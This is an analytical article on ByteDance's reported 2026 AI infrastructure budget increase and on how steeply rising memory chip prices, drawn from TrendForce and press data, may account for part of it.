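# Rising memory chip prices and ByteDance's higher 2026 AI budget

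## What was reported about ByteDance's budget in May 2026

In May 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was planning to spend more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) that year on AI infrastructure, meaning chips, servers and data centres. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported the figure on 9 May in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, citing two people familiar with the matter. Both said the new total was at least 25% above a preliminary plan of 160 billion yuan from late 2025. Only one of them gave reasons, saying the increase was necessary because of ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips.

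ByteDance is a private company based in Beijing that runs TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, the news app Toutiao and the AI chatbot Doubao. It made a profit of roughly $50 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), so it can use earnings to pay for much of its construction.

Every server contains memory chips, which hold the data that its processor is using or will soon need. Their prices had climbed steeply by the time Feng's article appeared. Some of ByteDance's extra money may therefore be for more or better equipment (a volume effect), and some may cover higher prices for the same equipment (a price effect). Feng's source did not divide the money between the two, and ByteDance has published no breakdown, so any figure for memory's share is an estimate.

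### One person's two reasons

Two people gave the 200 billion yuan total and the comparison with 160 billion, but only one gave reasons for the increase, naming the commitment to AI first and the cost of memory second.

The sentence mentions AI ambitions before memory, but that order doesn't establish that AI ambitions were the main cause. Feng paraphrased the person instead of quoting them, so the order may be the reporter's. Even if it was the speaker's, people often list causes without weighing them. The safest reading is that someone who knew about the budget thought both mattered, and nothing in the sentence suggests that memory was the bigger cause.

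Other outlets soon repeated the story, and several put more emphasis on memory costs. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, opened its summary with a 25% rise in spending "as rising memory chip costs continue to push up expenses", and credited this to "people familiar with the matter". It mentioned ByteDance's commitment to AI only in the last sentence, which cited "a source". Anyone who read only the opening would have thought that memory costs were the sole cause and that more than one person had said so. TechNode had taken the story from IThome, a Chinese-language site whose article was itself a summary. TelecomLive's *ByteDance targets 25% rise in AI infrastructure spending* also puts memory costs first and the company's AI plans second. Both outlets dropped the qualifiers from "more than 200 billion" and "at least 25%".

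The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* keeps the original order and the open-ended total, but it states the two reasons as fact, without saying that they came from one unnamed person. Zhang (2026), in *ByteDance (字节跳动) Raises 2026 AI Infrastructure Budget to 200 Billion RMB*, listed high-bandwidth memory, a kind that comes attached to AI chips, among the components whose prices were soaring. Feng's source had mentioned memory chips without naming a kind. The addition matters because buyers pay for high-bandwidth memory differently from other memory.

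None of the four outlets cited a source of its own, and all the May 2026 reports of the memory explanation trace back to one conversation.

Feng's readers have little basis for judging how far to trust that conversation, because the source is described only as "familiar with the matter." The Associated Press has strict rules on anonymity and asks its journalists to describe an unnamed source as specifically as they can. The San Francisco Chronicle's policy calls for some indication of the source's expertise and closeness to primary information. Feng's phrase indicates neither, and could equally describe a finance manager who could see the purchasing budget or a supplier's salesperson who had heard the total and guessed at the causes from the state of the market.

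A person whom the newspaper's reporters judged to be informed gave memory costs as one of two reasons for the increase. The claim is easy to believe, since memory prices were rising for all buyers. But the person did not say how much of the increase was due to memory, and it should not be assumed to be half. The account also does not show whether ByteDance would have raised the budget because of memory prices alone, or whether its executives would explain the decision in the same way. The person's motive is also unknown. An insider might be more comfortable citing component prices than a race with rivals, while a supplier might prefer to talk about demand. There is no evidence of either motive, but neither can be ruled out.

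The total is better supported, though the two people may have seen the same document or heard the same briefing. It also reflected plans at one point in time. By 27 May, ByteDance was discussing as much as $70 billion for the year, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

Neither TechNode nor Zhang carried any statement from ByteDance about the May figure. *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, 2025) noted that the company did not respond when the *Financial Times* asked about the earlier plan, and it had not responded to Reuters about its 2025 budget either. By not responding, ByteDance neither confirmed nor denied the reports. Because it is not listed on a stock market, it does not have to publish accounts that would eventually show what it spent. Even its profits tend to become public through unnamed people, such as the three who supplied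 the first-half 2026 figure in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

### The December plan

Feng's sources measured the increase against a figure of 160 billion yuan, which became public on 23 December 2025 when the *Financial Times* reported it, also citing two people familiar with the matter. As Zhang and Xing relayed those people's account, this was ByteDance's preliminary capital expenditure plan for 2026, compared with 150 billion yuan for AI infrastructure in 2025. About 85 billion yuan of the 2026 total was for advanced AI processors. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report, according to its version of the story in Business Recorder, *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025).

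The table sets these amounts beside the May figure and separates what people reported from what follows by arithmetic.

| Item | Billion yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2025 | about 150 | Reported |
| December plan for 2026 | 160 | Reported |
| AI processors within the December plan | about 85 | Reported |
| Everything else within the December plan | about 75 | Calculated |
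| May budget for 2026 | more than 200 | Reported |
| Increase of the May budget over the December plan | more than 40 | Calculated |
| Increase of the May budget over 2025 spending | more than 50 | Calculated |

In December, ByteDance planned to raise its budget by 10 billion yuan, or about 7%, from the year before. Less than five months later, it had added at least another 40 billion yuan to that plan.

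The 40 billion yuan increase is a minimum, because reports put the May total at "more than" 200 billion yuan. If the true total was 210 billion, the increase was 50 billion, or 31%; if it was 220 billion, the increase was 60 billion, or 37.5%. The higher the true total, the smaller the share of the increase that a given rise in memory costs would explain. For example, if higher memory prices added 20 billion yuan to ByteDance's costs, they would account for half of a 40 billion increase but only a third of a 60 billion one. Some outlets left out the words "more than", which made the total look exact.

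Reuters converted the December plan to $22.74 billion, while TelecomLive gave $29.4 billion for the 200 billion yuan reported in May. The budget appears to grow by 29% in dollars, rather than 25% in yuan, because the yuan strengthened between the two reports. Comparing the budgets in yuan avoids this exchange-rate effect.

The December plan was also "preliminary", and drafts can grow for routine reasons, such as a department sending in its request late. Feng's sources compared the May total with a plan that people at ByteDance had "discussed", and neither they nor the *Financial Times*'s sources said whether management ever adopted it. Part of the 40 billion may therefore be the usual difference between an early proposal and a finished budget. That part would still be spending on more equipment, so it belongs with the volume effect, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that ByteDance had changed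 its mind about AI.

In December, ByteDance planned to place a test order for 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips at around $20,000 each. The order would total $400 million, or roughly 2.8 billion yuan at the December exchange rate, a small part of the 85 billion yuan planned for processors. The people who described the plan said that capital expenditure could rise significantly if the company were free to buy more. When Feng wrote in May, Washington had approved H200 exports to China, but Beijing had still not let local companies import them. The budget had therefore risen without the one change that sources had said in December could raise it significantly. Feng also reported that ByteDance was giving a proportionally larger part of its budget to Chinese AI chips.

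The figure of 85 billion yuan for processors is uncertain. On 31 December the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy the H200 in China, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025. Rajan (2025), who summarised that report for Reuters, said the agency could not immediately verify it. The *Financial Times* also reported 85 billion, but as planned spending on all AI processors in 2026. Both reports could be right, because the 100 billion depended on H200 sales and the *Financial Times*'s sources also expected a larger budget in that case. But if ByteDance had already spent 85 billion on Nvidia chips alone in 2025, a budget of 85 billion for all processors in 2026 would allow no growth in processor spending, which would be odd for a company trying to expand quickly. Someone may also have attached the number to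 the wrong year. The *Financial Times* figure is the better one to use for the 2026 split, because it came from the same people as the 160 billion yuan figure for the whole plan. ByteDance has not confirmed the plan.

The 2025 baseline is also slightly uncertain. Reuters' *ByteDance plans $20 billion capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025) cited two people who put the company's whole capital budget at more than 150 billion yuan, much of it for AI. By December, the *Financial Times*'s sources described 150 billion yuan as AI infrastructure spending. Because the two figures cover slightly different spending, the growth from 2025 to 2026 is less certain than the difference between the December and May plans.

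### Capital expenditure and the kinds of memory

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as servers, chips and buildings. Rent, electricity and wages are operating expenses. The distinction matters for ByteDance because it spends billions of dollars leasing data centres outside China, where it can legally use Nvidia's most advanced chips. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B* (2025) explains that companies generally count such leases as operating expenses. If the owner of a leased data centre pays more for memory and raises ByteDance's rent to cover it, the increase should not show up in the 200 billion yuan capex budget.

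An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H200, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. They work alongside a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs the server's operating system and assigns work to the accelerators. The Standard (2025), a Hong Kong newspaper, wrongly reported that ByteDance itself had announced 85 billion yuan for "the AI CPU". The money was for accelerators, and the figure came from unnamed people.

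A server for AI work contains memory of several kinds, in different places:

- **Conventional DRAM** is ordinary working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. In a server it takes the form of long, thin modules in slots beside the CPU.
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** is DRAM in a vertical stack, built for very fast transfer of data. It sits right next to the accelerator, inside the same package; an H200 comes with its HBM already in place.
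- **NAND flash** keeps its data without power. In a server it sits inside solid-state drives, or SSDs, which usually slide into bays at the front of the machine.

A chatbot uses all of them. The model's files stay on the SSDs until the server starts the program, then pass through the DRAM beside the CPU into the HBM, where the accelerator can read them quickly enough to compose an answer. Adding flash will not make up for a shortage of HBM because flash is far too slow.

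A buyer normally pays for HBM as part of the price of the accelerator, so in the December plan it presumably falls within the 85 billion yuan for AI processors. Conventional DRAM and SSDs would then come out of the other 75 billion, along with CPUs, networking equipment and buildings. A rise in DRAM prices raises ByteDance's server bill directly, but a rise in HBM prices affects the company only if the chip designer charges more for the accelerator.

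Large buyers rarely pay the price in daily market reports, which is usually the spot price for chips needed immediately. They negotiate a contract price with the manufacturers, usually for a quarter at a time. When ByteDance's planners drew up the December plan, they therefore had to guess at contract prices for up to four quarters ahead. Prices were already rising, and a careful planner would have allowed for some further increase. The 160 billion yuan already included any increase they allowed for, so only the increase they didn't foresee can help explain the rise to 200 billion.

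## How far memory prices rose, and why

Contract prices for conventional DRAM almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by roughly another 60% in the second. These figures come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that surveys the memory trade and forecasts prices each quarter. Its forecasts in late 2025 and early 2026 were repeatedly too low, so a company that based its annual budget on them could have run short of money within weeks.

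### The price series

The table shows TrendForce's percentage changes from one quarter to the next, with the date of each forecast. "4Q25" means the fourth quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM: forecast | Conventional DRAM: outcome | NAND flash: forecast | NAND flash: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | 18–23% (29 Oct) | 45–50% (estimate of 27 Nov) | – | Enterprise SSDs up about 35% over the whole half-year |
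| 1Q26 | 55–60% (5 Jan), then 90–95% (2 Feb) | 93–98% | 33–38% (5 Jan), then 55–60% (2 Feb) | About 60% |
| 2Q26 | 58–63% (31 Mar) | No firm figure; revenue fits the forecast | 70–75% (31 Mar) | Higher than expected |
| 3Q26 | 13–18% (3 July) | 13–18% (estimate of early Oct); possibly nearer 20% | 10–15% (3 July) | No firm figure |
| 4Q26 | 10–15% (early Oct) | Quarter not over | 15–20% (early Oct) | Quarter not over |

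TrendForce at first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 8–13% in 4Q25. Its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18–23% on 29 October, and by 27 November the firm expected 45–50%, according to SemiMedia, an electronics news site. The makers' results are consistent with the last forecast. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reported that Samsung's average selling price rose by about 40% and SK hynix's by somewhere in the mid-20s, but both averages include HBM, whose price moves less.

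TrendForce also raised its forecast for the next quarter. Its *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) predicted that prices would rise 55–60%. Four weeks later, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast to 90–95%, partly because PC makers had shipped more machines than expected and run short of memory. Prices rose 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), published on 1 June.

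The NAND figures are less complete. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* put the first-quarter rise at about 60%. In comments reproduced in Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*, TrendForce said second-quarter contracts had settled higher than expected, but it did not say by how much.

Successive percentage rises compound. If the 4Q25 contract price is 100, a rise of 95.5%, the midpoint of TrendForce's range, takes the index to 195.5 in 1Q26. A further rise of 60.5% takes it to about 314 in 2Q26 (195.5 × 1.605). The next table continues the calculation, using actual price rises where TrendForce or the press reported them and forecasts elsewhere.

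| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, midpoint | Conventional DRAM, range | NAND flash, midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Starting point |
| 1Q26 | 196 | 193–198 | 160 | Calculated from outcomes |
| 2Q26 | 314 | 305–323 | 276 | Calculated from forecasts |
| 3Q26 | 362 | 345–381 | 311 | Calculated from an estimate (DRAM) and a forecast (NAND) |
| 4Q26 | 408 | 379–438 | 365 | Calculated from forecasts |

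Most of the rise came in the first half of the year. A company that spread its DRAM purchases evenly over the four quarters of 2026 would pay about 320 on average.

The table covers memory for all devices, but cloud providers mostly buy memory made for servers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (25 August 2026) estimated that server DRAM prices would rise by about 270% over 2026 and enterprise SSD prices by 235%, to 370 and 335 on the table's scale. Both figures are a little below the averages for all devices, which may therefore slightly overstate what data centre buyers paid by the end of the year.

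### Conflicting figures for the second and third quarters

In October, Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short wire report on a Chinese financial news site, gave much larger increases. It reported that DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in 2Q26 and 40% in 3Q26, and forecast a further 20% rise in 4Q26, attributing the figures to TrendForce. These increases would put the index at 352 in 2Q26 and 493 in 3Q26.

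The item also said TrendForce was citing multiple reports, which probably explains the gap. The higher series probably consists of press figures passed on by TrendForce's news desk, which is separate from its research team and summarises press stories, as in *Samsung Reportedly Seeks Up to 20% 3Q26 DRAM Price Increase* (2026). Sina's *AI“吃内存”，DRAM四季度价格还要涨20%* (2026), a longer version of the story, includes a chart of spot prices from Money Today, a South Korean newspaper. Some of the numbers may also describe one product instead of the whole market. For example, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated a second-quarter rise of at least 70–75% for one common type of phone memory.

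Industry revenue provides a check on price estimates because it depends on both price and the amount shipped. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* reports that revenue grew by 59.5% from the previous quarter, while shipments, measured in bits, grew only modestly. If HBM made up a tenth of revenue and its price did not change, an 80% rise in other DRAM prices would have raised revenue by 72% on level shipments. Shipments would have had to fall by about 7% for revenue to grow by only 59.5%, but they grew. Under the same HBM assumptions, shipment growth of up to 5% implies that conventional DRAM prices rose by between 58% and 66%, which is close to TrendForce's forecast.

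DRAM revenue grew by 24.5% in 3Q26, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A 40% price rise would again require shipments to have fallen, by about 11%, although TrendForce had expected them to grow modestly. If shipments grew by 5%, prices rose by about 19%, which is more than TrendForce's 13–18%. In July, suppliers had signalled increases of around 30%, according to Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026), and Samsung was reportedly asking for up to 20%. A shift towards more expensive products can also raise revenue without any change in contract prices, so it is uncertain whether those prices exceeded TrendForce's range.

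Counterpoint, a rival research firm, independently found that DRAM revenue in 3Q26 was 369% higher than a year earlier on only about 4% more shipments, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price had therefore risen to about 4.5 times its level a year before. Over the same period, conventional DRAM rose to 5.3 times its earlier price in TrendForce's series, and to 7.3 times by the Chinese report's percentages. Counterpoint's average should be lower than either because it includes HBM, which rose less, but it is much more consistent with TrendForce's series. For 2Q26, the quarter in which ByteDance's May budget became public, 58–63% is therefore the better figure.

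### What buyers knew in December and in May

Large buyers already knew that memory was becoming expensive when ByteDance's December plan became public. In October, TrendForce had forecast that contract prices for DDR5, the current generation of conventional DRAM, would rise through 2026. On 8 December, *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* (Jo, 2025) described how AI chips were drawing manufacturing capacity away from ordinary memory.

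The size of the coming rise was much harder to foresee. TrendForce published its first forecast for 1Q26 on 5 January, thirteen days after the plan became public. The next day, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK Reportedly Hike Server DRAM Prices 60-70%* (2026) relayed a South Korean newspaper's report that Samsung and SK hynix were asking large customers for 60–70% more than in the previous quarter. A well-informed planner in December might therefore have allowed for a rise of 55–70% in the first quarter, with smaller rises later. TrendForce's January forecast implied an index of about 158 in 1Q26, but the index reached 196, which was 24% higher.

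How much ByteDance assumed memory prices would rise is unknown. Its planners might have allowed for a larger increase if they were cautious, after seeing the 4Q25 forecast climb from 8–13% to 45–50% in two months, or a smaller one if they worked from an early draft, especially one that used prices from the summer of 2025.

By 9 May 2026, when Feng's article appeared, TrendForce had put the first-quarter rise at 90–95% and forecast a further 58–63% for the second quarter in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). Together these figures put the index between 300 and 318. Conventional DRAM therefore cost about three times as much as in the quarter when ByteDance's planners drew up the December plan, and anyone who followed the trade press could have known this. A buyer as large as ByteDance also knew the prices in its own contracts, which may have been higher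 or lower than the survey average.

It was still unclear how prices would move in the second half of the year. In February, *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) said that prices were nowhere near their peak. In April, Wccftech's *Peak DRAM Prices In Sight* argued that the peak was close, because Samsung and SK hynix would not be so keen to lock in current prices if they expected much higher ones. Contract prices rose again in the third quarter, so the peak had not arrived. But the increases had become far smaller, and a company that set its budget in May by extending the first-half trend would have set aside too much for memory.

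### Why memory ran short

The shortage began in the factories, where memory makers cut chips from thin discs of silicon called wafers and can process only so many wafers a month. By the end of 2026, HBM will take about 22% of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers but supply only about 9% of the industry's bits, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). These shares imply that a gigabyte of HBM needs nearly three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of other DRAM. When a maker switches wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, those wafers therefore yield only about 35% as much capacity as before.

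HBM alone cannot explain why prices nearly doubled in three months, though. TrendForce put HBM's share of wafers at 18% at the end of 2025, so that share rises by only about four percentage points over all of 2026. Demand for ordinary server memory rose more suddenly.

Companies first bought AI servers mainly to train models. As more people and businesses used the trained models, cloud providers also needed general-purpose servers, because AI programs that search the web, run code or query databases for users do much of that work on CPUs. Those servers use RDIMMs, the standard server memory modules. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that cloud providers widened their orders in 4Q25 from the largest modules to RDIMMs of many sizes. Larger models and longer conversations also increase the data a server must keep at hand while it generates an answer, which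 raises demand for server DRAM and enterprise SSDs.

Makers then moved capacity towards the customers who paid most. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took about 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so their decisions largely determined what everyone else could buy. They prioritised server products and cut supplies to makers of PCs, phones and televisions. Some companies also converted NAND lines to DRAM because DRAM earned more, which helped spread the shortage to storage. Smaller makers such as Taiwan's Nanya picked up orders for older kinds of memory, and their prices rose sharply too.

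Memory supply is slow to respond to higher prices because a new factory takes years to build and bring up to full output. Until then, a maker can get more bits from each wafer by shrinking its circuits. Samsung's newest process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than one from two generations earlier, according to Patel and colleagues.

Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density has only about doubled over the past decade, compared with roughly a hundredfold increase per decade when the industry was advancing fastest. TrendForce saw little chance of much new NAND capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

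With supply almost fixed, prices depended on how much the keenest buyers would pay. An AI data centre without memory earns nothing, so cloud providers accepted large increases to secure delivery, and other customers had to follow or lose their allocation. Some of this buying was stockpiling. According to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), a CPU shortage delayed server assembly in 2Q26 and DRAM piled up at US cloud providers, but they kept ordering because they expected 2027 to be worse. Buyers also economised by fitting some servers with 32 GB and 64 GB modules instead of 96 GB and 128 GB ones.

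### How long-term agreements slowed the rise

A long-term agreement reserves a volume of memory for a year or more. Many also set a highest and a lowest price around an agreed figure, an analyst at Counterpoint told GamesBeat. This range protects the buyer if the market price keeps rising and the maker if it falls. SK hynix signed such agreements earlier than its competitors, at prices that were soon below the market price. The analyst gave this as one reason why its revenue had grown more slowly than theirs.

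Cloud providers in North America and China were still negotiating annual agreements in January 2026. Some agreements signed from the second quarter onwards included price ceilings, and by the fourth quarter ceilings covered nearly half of the volume customers were buying, according to TrendForce. The firm says price increases were smaller late in the year because of these ceilings and because PC and phone makers could hardly afford to pay more.

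A price ceiling shifts more of the increase onto buyers that don't have one. If agreements limited price rises to 5% on half of all purchases, prices for the other half would have to rise by 20% for the average to rise by 12.5%, the midpoint of the 4Q26 forecast. TrendForce expected increases from 3Q26 onwards to fall mainly on customers without agreements and on purchases beyond the volume reserved under agreements. North American cloud providers did buy more than their reserved volume, and Evertiq reported that their extra RDIMM orders were the main reason contract prices rose that quarter.

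These ceilings came too late to limit the steep price rises in the first half of 2026. They matter more for what buyers paid after May, when a company's cost depended heavily on its own contracts.

### High-bandwidth memory became cheaper

HBM contract prices fell in 2026 while server DRAM prices rose sharply, according to TrendForce. This was mostly because the three big makers set HBM prices once a year, and buyers negotiated the early deals for 2026 while they had more bargaining power. Prices for HBM3e, then the main generation, were well below 2025 levels, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. The market turned in the makers' favor in the third quarter of 2025. Conventional DRAM prices, which are set quarterly for most customers, responded within months, but HBM prices could not fully adjust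 until the next annual round.

HBM3e once cost four or five times as much as server DDR5. By the second quarter of 2026, HBM sold for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, although it cost about three times as much to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. From the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of 64 GB server modules brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, which gave makers a reason to favour ordinary server memory.

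The memory chips in ByteDance's budget whose prices had soared by May were therefore mainly those outside the accelerator. Zhang included HBM among the components with soaring prices, which does not fit TrendForce's account of 2026 contracts. An accelerator may still have become more expensive for other reasons, and a chip designer that had to buy HBM outside the annual contracts may have paid much more.

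### The outlook for 2027

TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but slowly. At an event in Seoul on 18 November, it forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases would raise prices by between 8% and 31% over the year. At the midpoints of the quarterly ranges, the index would rise from 408 at the end of 2026 to about 486 at the end of 2027. Counterpoint expects smaller rises through the first quarter and stable prices from around the middle of the year.

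Prices for HBM, the memory inside accelerators, should catch up in the next round of contracts. TrendForce said in August that they could rise by 70–140% in 2027. HBM prices would then be rising much faster than prices for the memory used with CPUs, the reverse of 2026.

Forecasts of supply differ more. TrendForce expects the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027, helped by new factories in the second half. In July, however, it expected RDIMM supply to grow by only 15–20%, much more slowly than shipments of server CPUs. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Both TrendForce and these sources could be right if the sources buy memory for PCs and other consumer goods, since makers are still moving capacity from these products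 to servers. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported TrendForce's view that PC DRAM supply may decline in 2027.

Past booms suggest that prices may fall rather than level off. Patel, Wang and Xie found that earlier booms tended to peak and reverse within one or two years, as makers built too many factories and customers stopped hoarding. After the boom of the early 1990s, prices fell by more than 60%. They expect this boom to last longer because supply is harder to expand. Price floors in long-term agreements should also soften a fall. But on 2 December, Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that DRAM prices had set records for ten months in a row and that some companies, including Chinese ones, were putting off purchases because memory had become too expensive.

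## How much of an AI data centre budget goes on memory

Estimates of memory's share of large cloud providers' capital expenditure in 2026 range from 30% to 52%, compared with about 8% in 2023 and 2024. When memory prices rise, cloud providers pay more for ordinary server memory within a quarter or so, but they may not pay more for HBM until the following year, when the accelerator containing it goes up in price.

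### Who negotiates the price

The company that designs an accelerator buys the HBM for it. According to I-Connect007, Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 annual contracts in May 2025, before the market turned. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* reports that a new supplier's entry also helped hold down 2026 prices. According to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), contract prices for HBM4, the newest generation, were flat in the second and third quarters of 2026 and were forecast to stay flat in the fourth.

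When HBM prices rise, the chip designer decides when to pass the increase on. In August 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes for Vera Rubin* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that servers with Nvidia chips would cost some of the biggest customers over 15% more. The increase applied to systems shipped in early 2027 and varied with the amount of memory inside. TrendForce (2026) also reported that the bank UBS expected the average price of HBM to rise by about 79% in 2027. Hardly any of this could have affected the 2026 budget, which ByteDance revised in May.

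Cloud providers negotiate RDIMM contracts directly with memory makers, so they pay any higher contract price from the next quarter's deliveries, unless they have stockpiles or a price cap. I-Connect007 reports that cloud providers were already stockpiling DDR5 in the third quarter of 2025. Contract prices for enterprise SSDs also change quarterly, so higher flash prices affect budgets about as quickly.

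Nvidia's large rack systems are an exception. They use Nvidia's own CPUs with LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM also found in phones, and Nvidia buys this memory itself. A cloud provider that orders such a rack pays Nvidia's price for the whole system, so higher memory prices again reach the provider only when Nvidia raises that price.

General-purpose servers have no accelerators, and most of their cost is in the CPU, the RDIMMs and the SSDs. A cloud provider that supplies its own memory to the factory pays for a price rise directly, while one that buys finished machines pays when the manufacturer reprices them, which can also happen fast. Jeff Clarke, chief operating officer of the server maker Dell, called the pace of cost increases "unprecedented" in November 2025. AI servers are also using more CPUs. TrendForce reports that designs are shifting from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every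 four, or even one for every two, and each extra CPU needs its own DRAM.

### Nvidia's cheaper memory

Nvidia pays far less for DRAM than cloud providers do, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. SemiAnalysis calls these terms "VVP", short for "Very Very Preferred", according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). It argues that Nvidia's low prices also pull down market averages, which makes the shortage look milder than it is for everyone else. Nvidia's rival AMD doesn't get these terms, although its accelerators generally carry more memory.

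SemiAnalysis has not published what each customer pays, but its other figures allow a rough comparison between Nvidia's price and the open-market price. It estimated that Nvidia paid $8 a gigabyte for LPDDR5X in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. In early April, SemiAnalysis expected the open-market price to pass $10 during the second quarter. Nvidia's price would be at least 20% lower, though some of that difference may be due to the market rising between the two quarters.

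Nvidia's customers may not share the benefit. The Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's next rack system, was designed to hold about 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, which would cost $432,000 at $8 a gigabyte. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, put the cost at around $1.2 million, or about $22 a gigabyte, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026). The higher figure may include later price rises, the cost of making the modules and a markup by Nvidia, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

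TrendForce expected Nvidia to receive only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it wanted, despite its good terms. In response, Nvidia reportedly planned to halve the LPDDR5X in each rack, which would cut GF Securities' estimate to about $586,000. A buyer would spend less on memory because the rack contained less of it, even though the price per gigabyte rose.

### Two servers before and after the price rise

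Patel and Wong (2023), in *AI Server Cost Analysis*, priced a general-purpose server and an AI server in May 2023, well before the shortage. The general-purpose server cost a large buyer about $10,424. Its one terabyte of DRAM made up nearly 40% of that, or about $4 a gigabyte. The AI server was Nvidia's DGX H100, a ready-built machine with eight GPUs that sold for around $270,000 and held two terabytes of DRAM, not counting HBM.

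By May 2026, DDR5 cost $12 to $16 a gigabyte on large contracts, according to Framework, a laptop maker quoted by Tom's Hardware. A cloud provider may well have paid less. The table prices the DRAM in both machines at $14 a gigabyte and leaves everything else, including HBM, at its 2023 price.

| | General-purpose server | AI server (DGX H100) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2023 | $10,424 | about $270,000 | Reported |
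| DRAM, excluding HBM | 1 TB | 2 TB | Reported |
| DRAM cost at $4 per GB | $4,096 | $8,192 | Calculated |
| DRAM cost at $14 per GB | $14,336 | $28,672 | Calculated |
| Price with dearer DRAM | $20,664 | $290,480 | Calculated |
| Increase in price | 98% | 8% | Calculated |

The AI server holds twice as much DRAM as the general-purpose server, so its cost rises by twice as many dollars. But GPUs make up most of the AI server's price, so the percentage increase is small, while the general-purpose server almost doubles in price. At $12 a gigabyte, the general-purpose server's price would rise by 79% and the AI server's by 6%. At $16, the increases would be 118% and 9%.

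The jump from $4 to $14 is a little larger than the roughly threefold rise in conventional DRAM prices between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so the example slightly overstates the increase. But it leaves out the rise in flash prices. SSDs, which use flash, made up another 14.7% of the general-purpose server's cost, although Patel and Wong noted that many operators had already moved their storage to separate machines.

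Other estimates for general-purpose servers are similar. *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, February 2026) found that the cost of memory in a standard data centre server had risen within a year from $6,000–6,500 to $15,500–16,500, or from 45–48% to 65–70% of the cost of the parts. The midpoints imply that the total cost of parts rose 76%, from about $13,400 to $23,700, even before the second-quarter price rise. SHI's *Memory now accounts for 59% of server costs*, a reseller's page citing the research firm Gartner, gives a lower share for 2026 but also lists memory as the largest item.

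General-purpose servers can therefore account for most of the cost increase even when most of the budget goes on AI servers. In late 2025 TrendForce expected AI servers to make up 74% of the server market by value in 2026. If a company had planned to split its server spending that way, the increases in the table would raise its total server bill by about 31%. General-purpose servers, the other 26% of its planned spending, would account for about 25 of those 31 percentage points.

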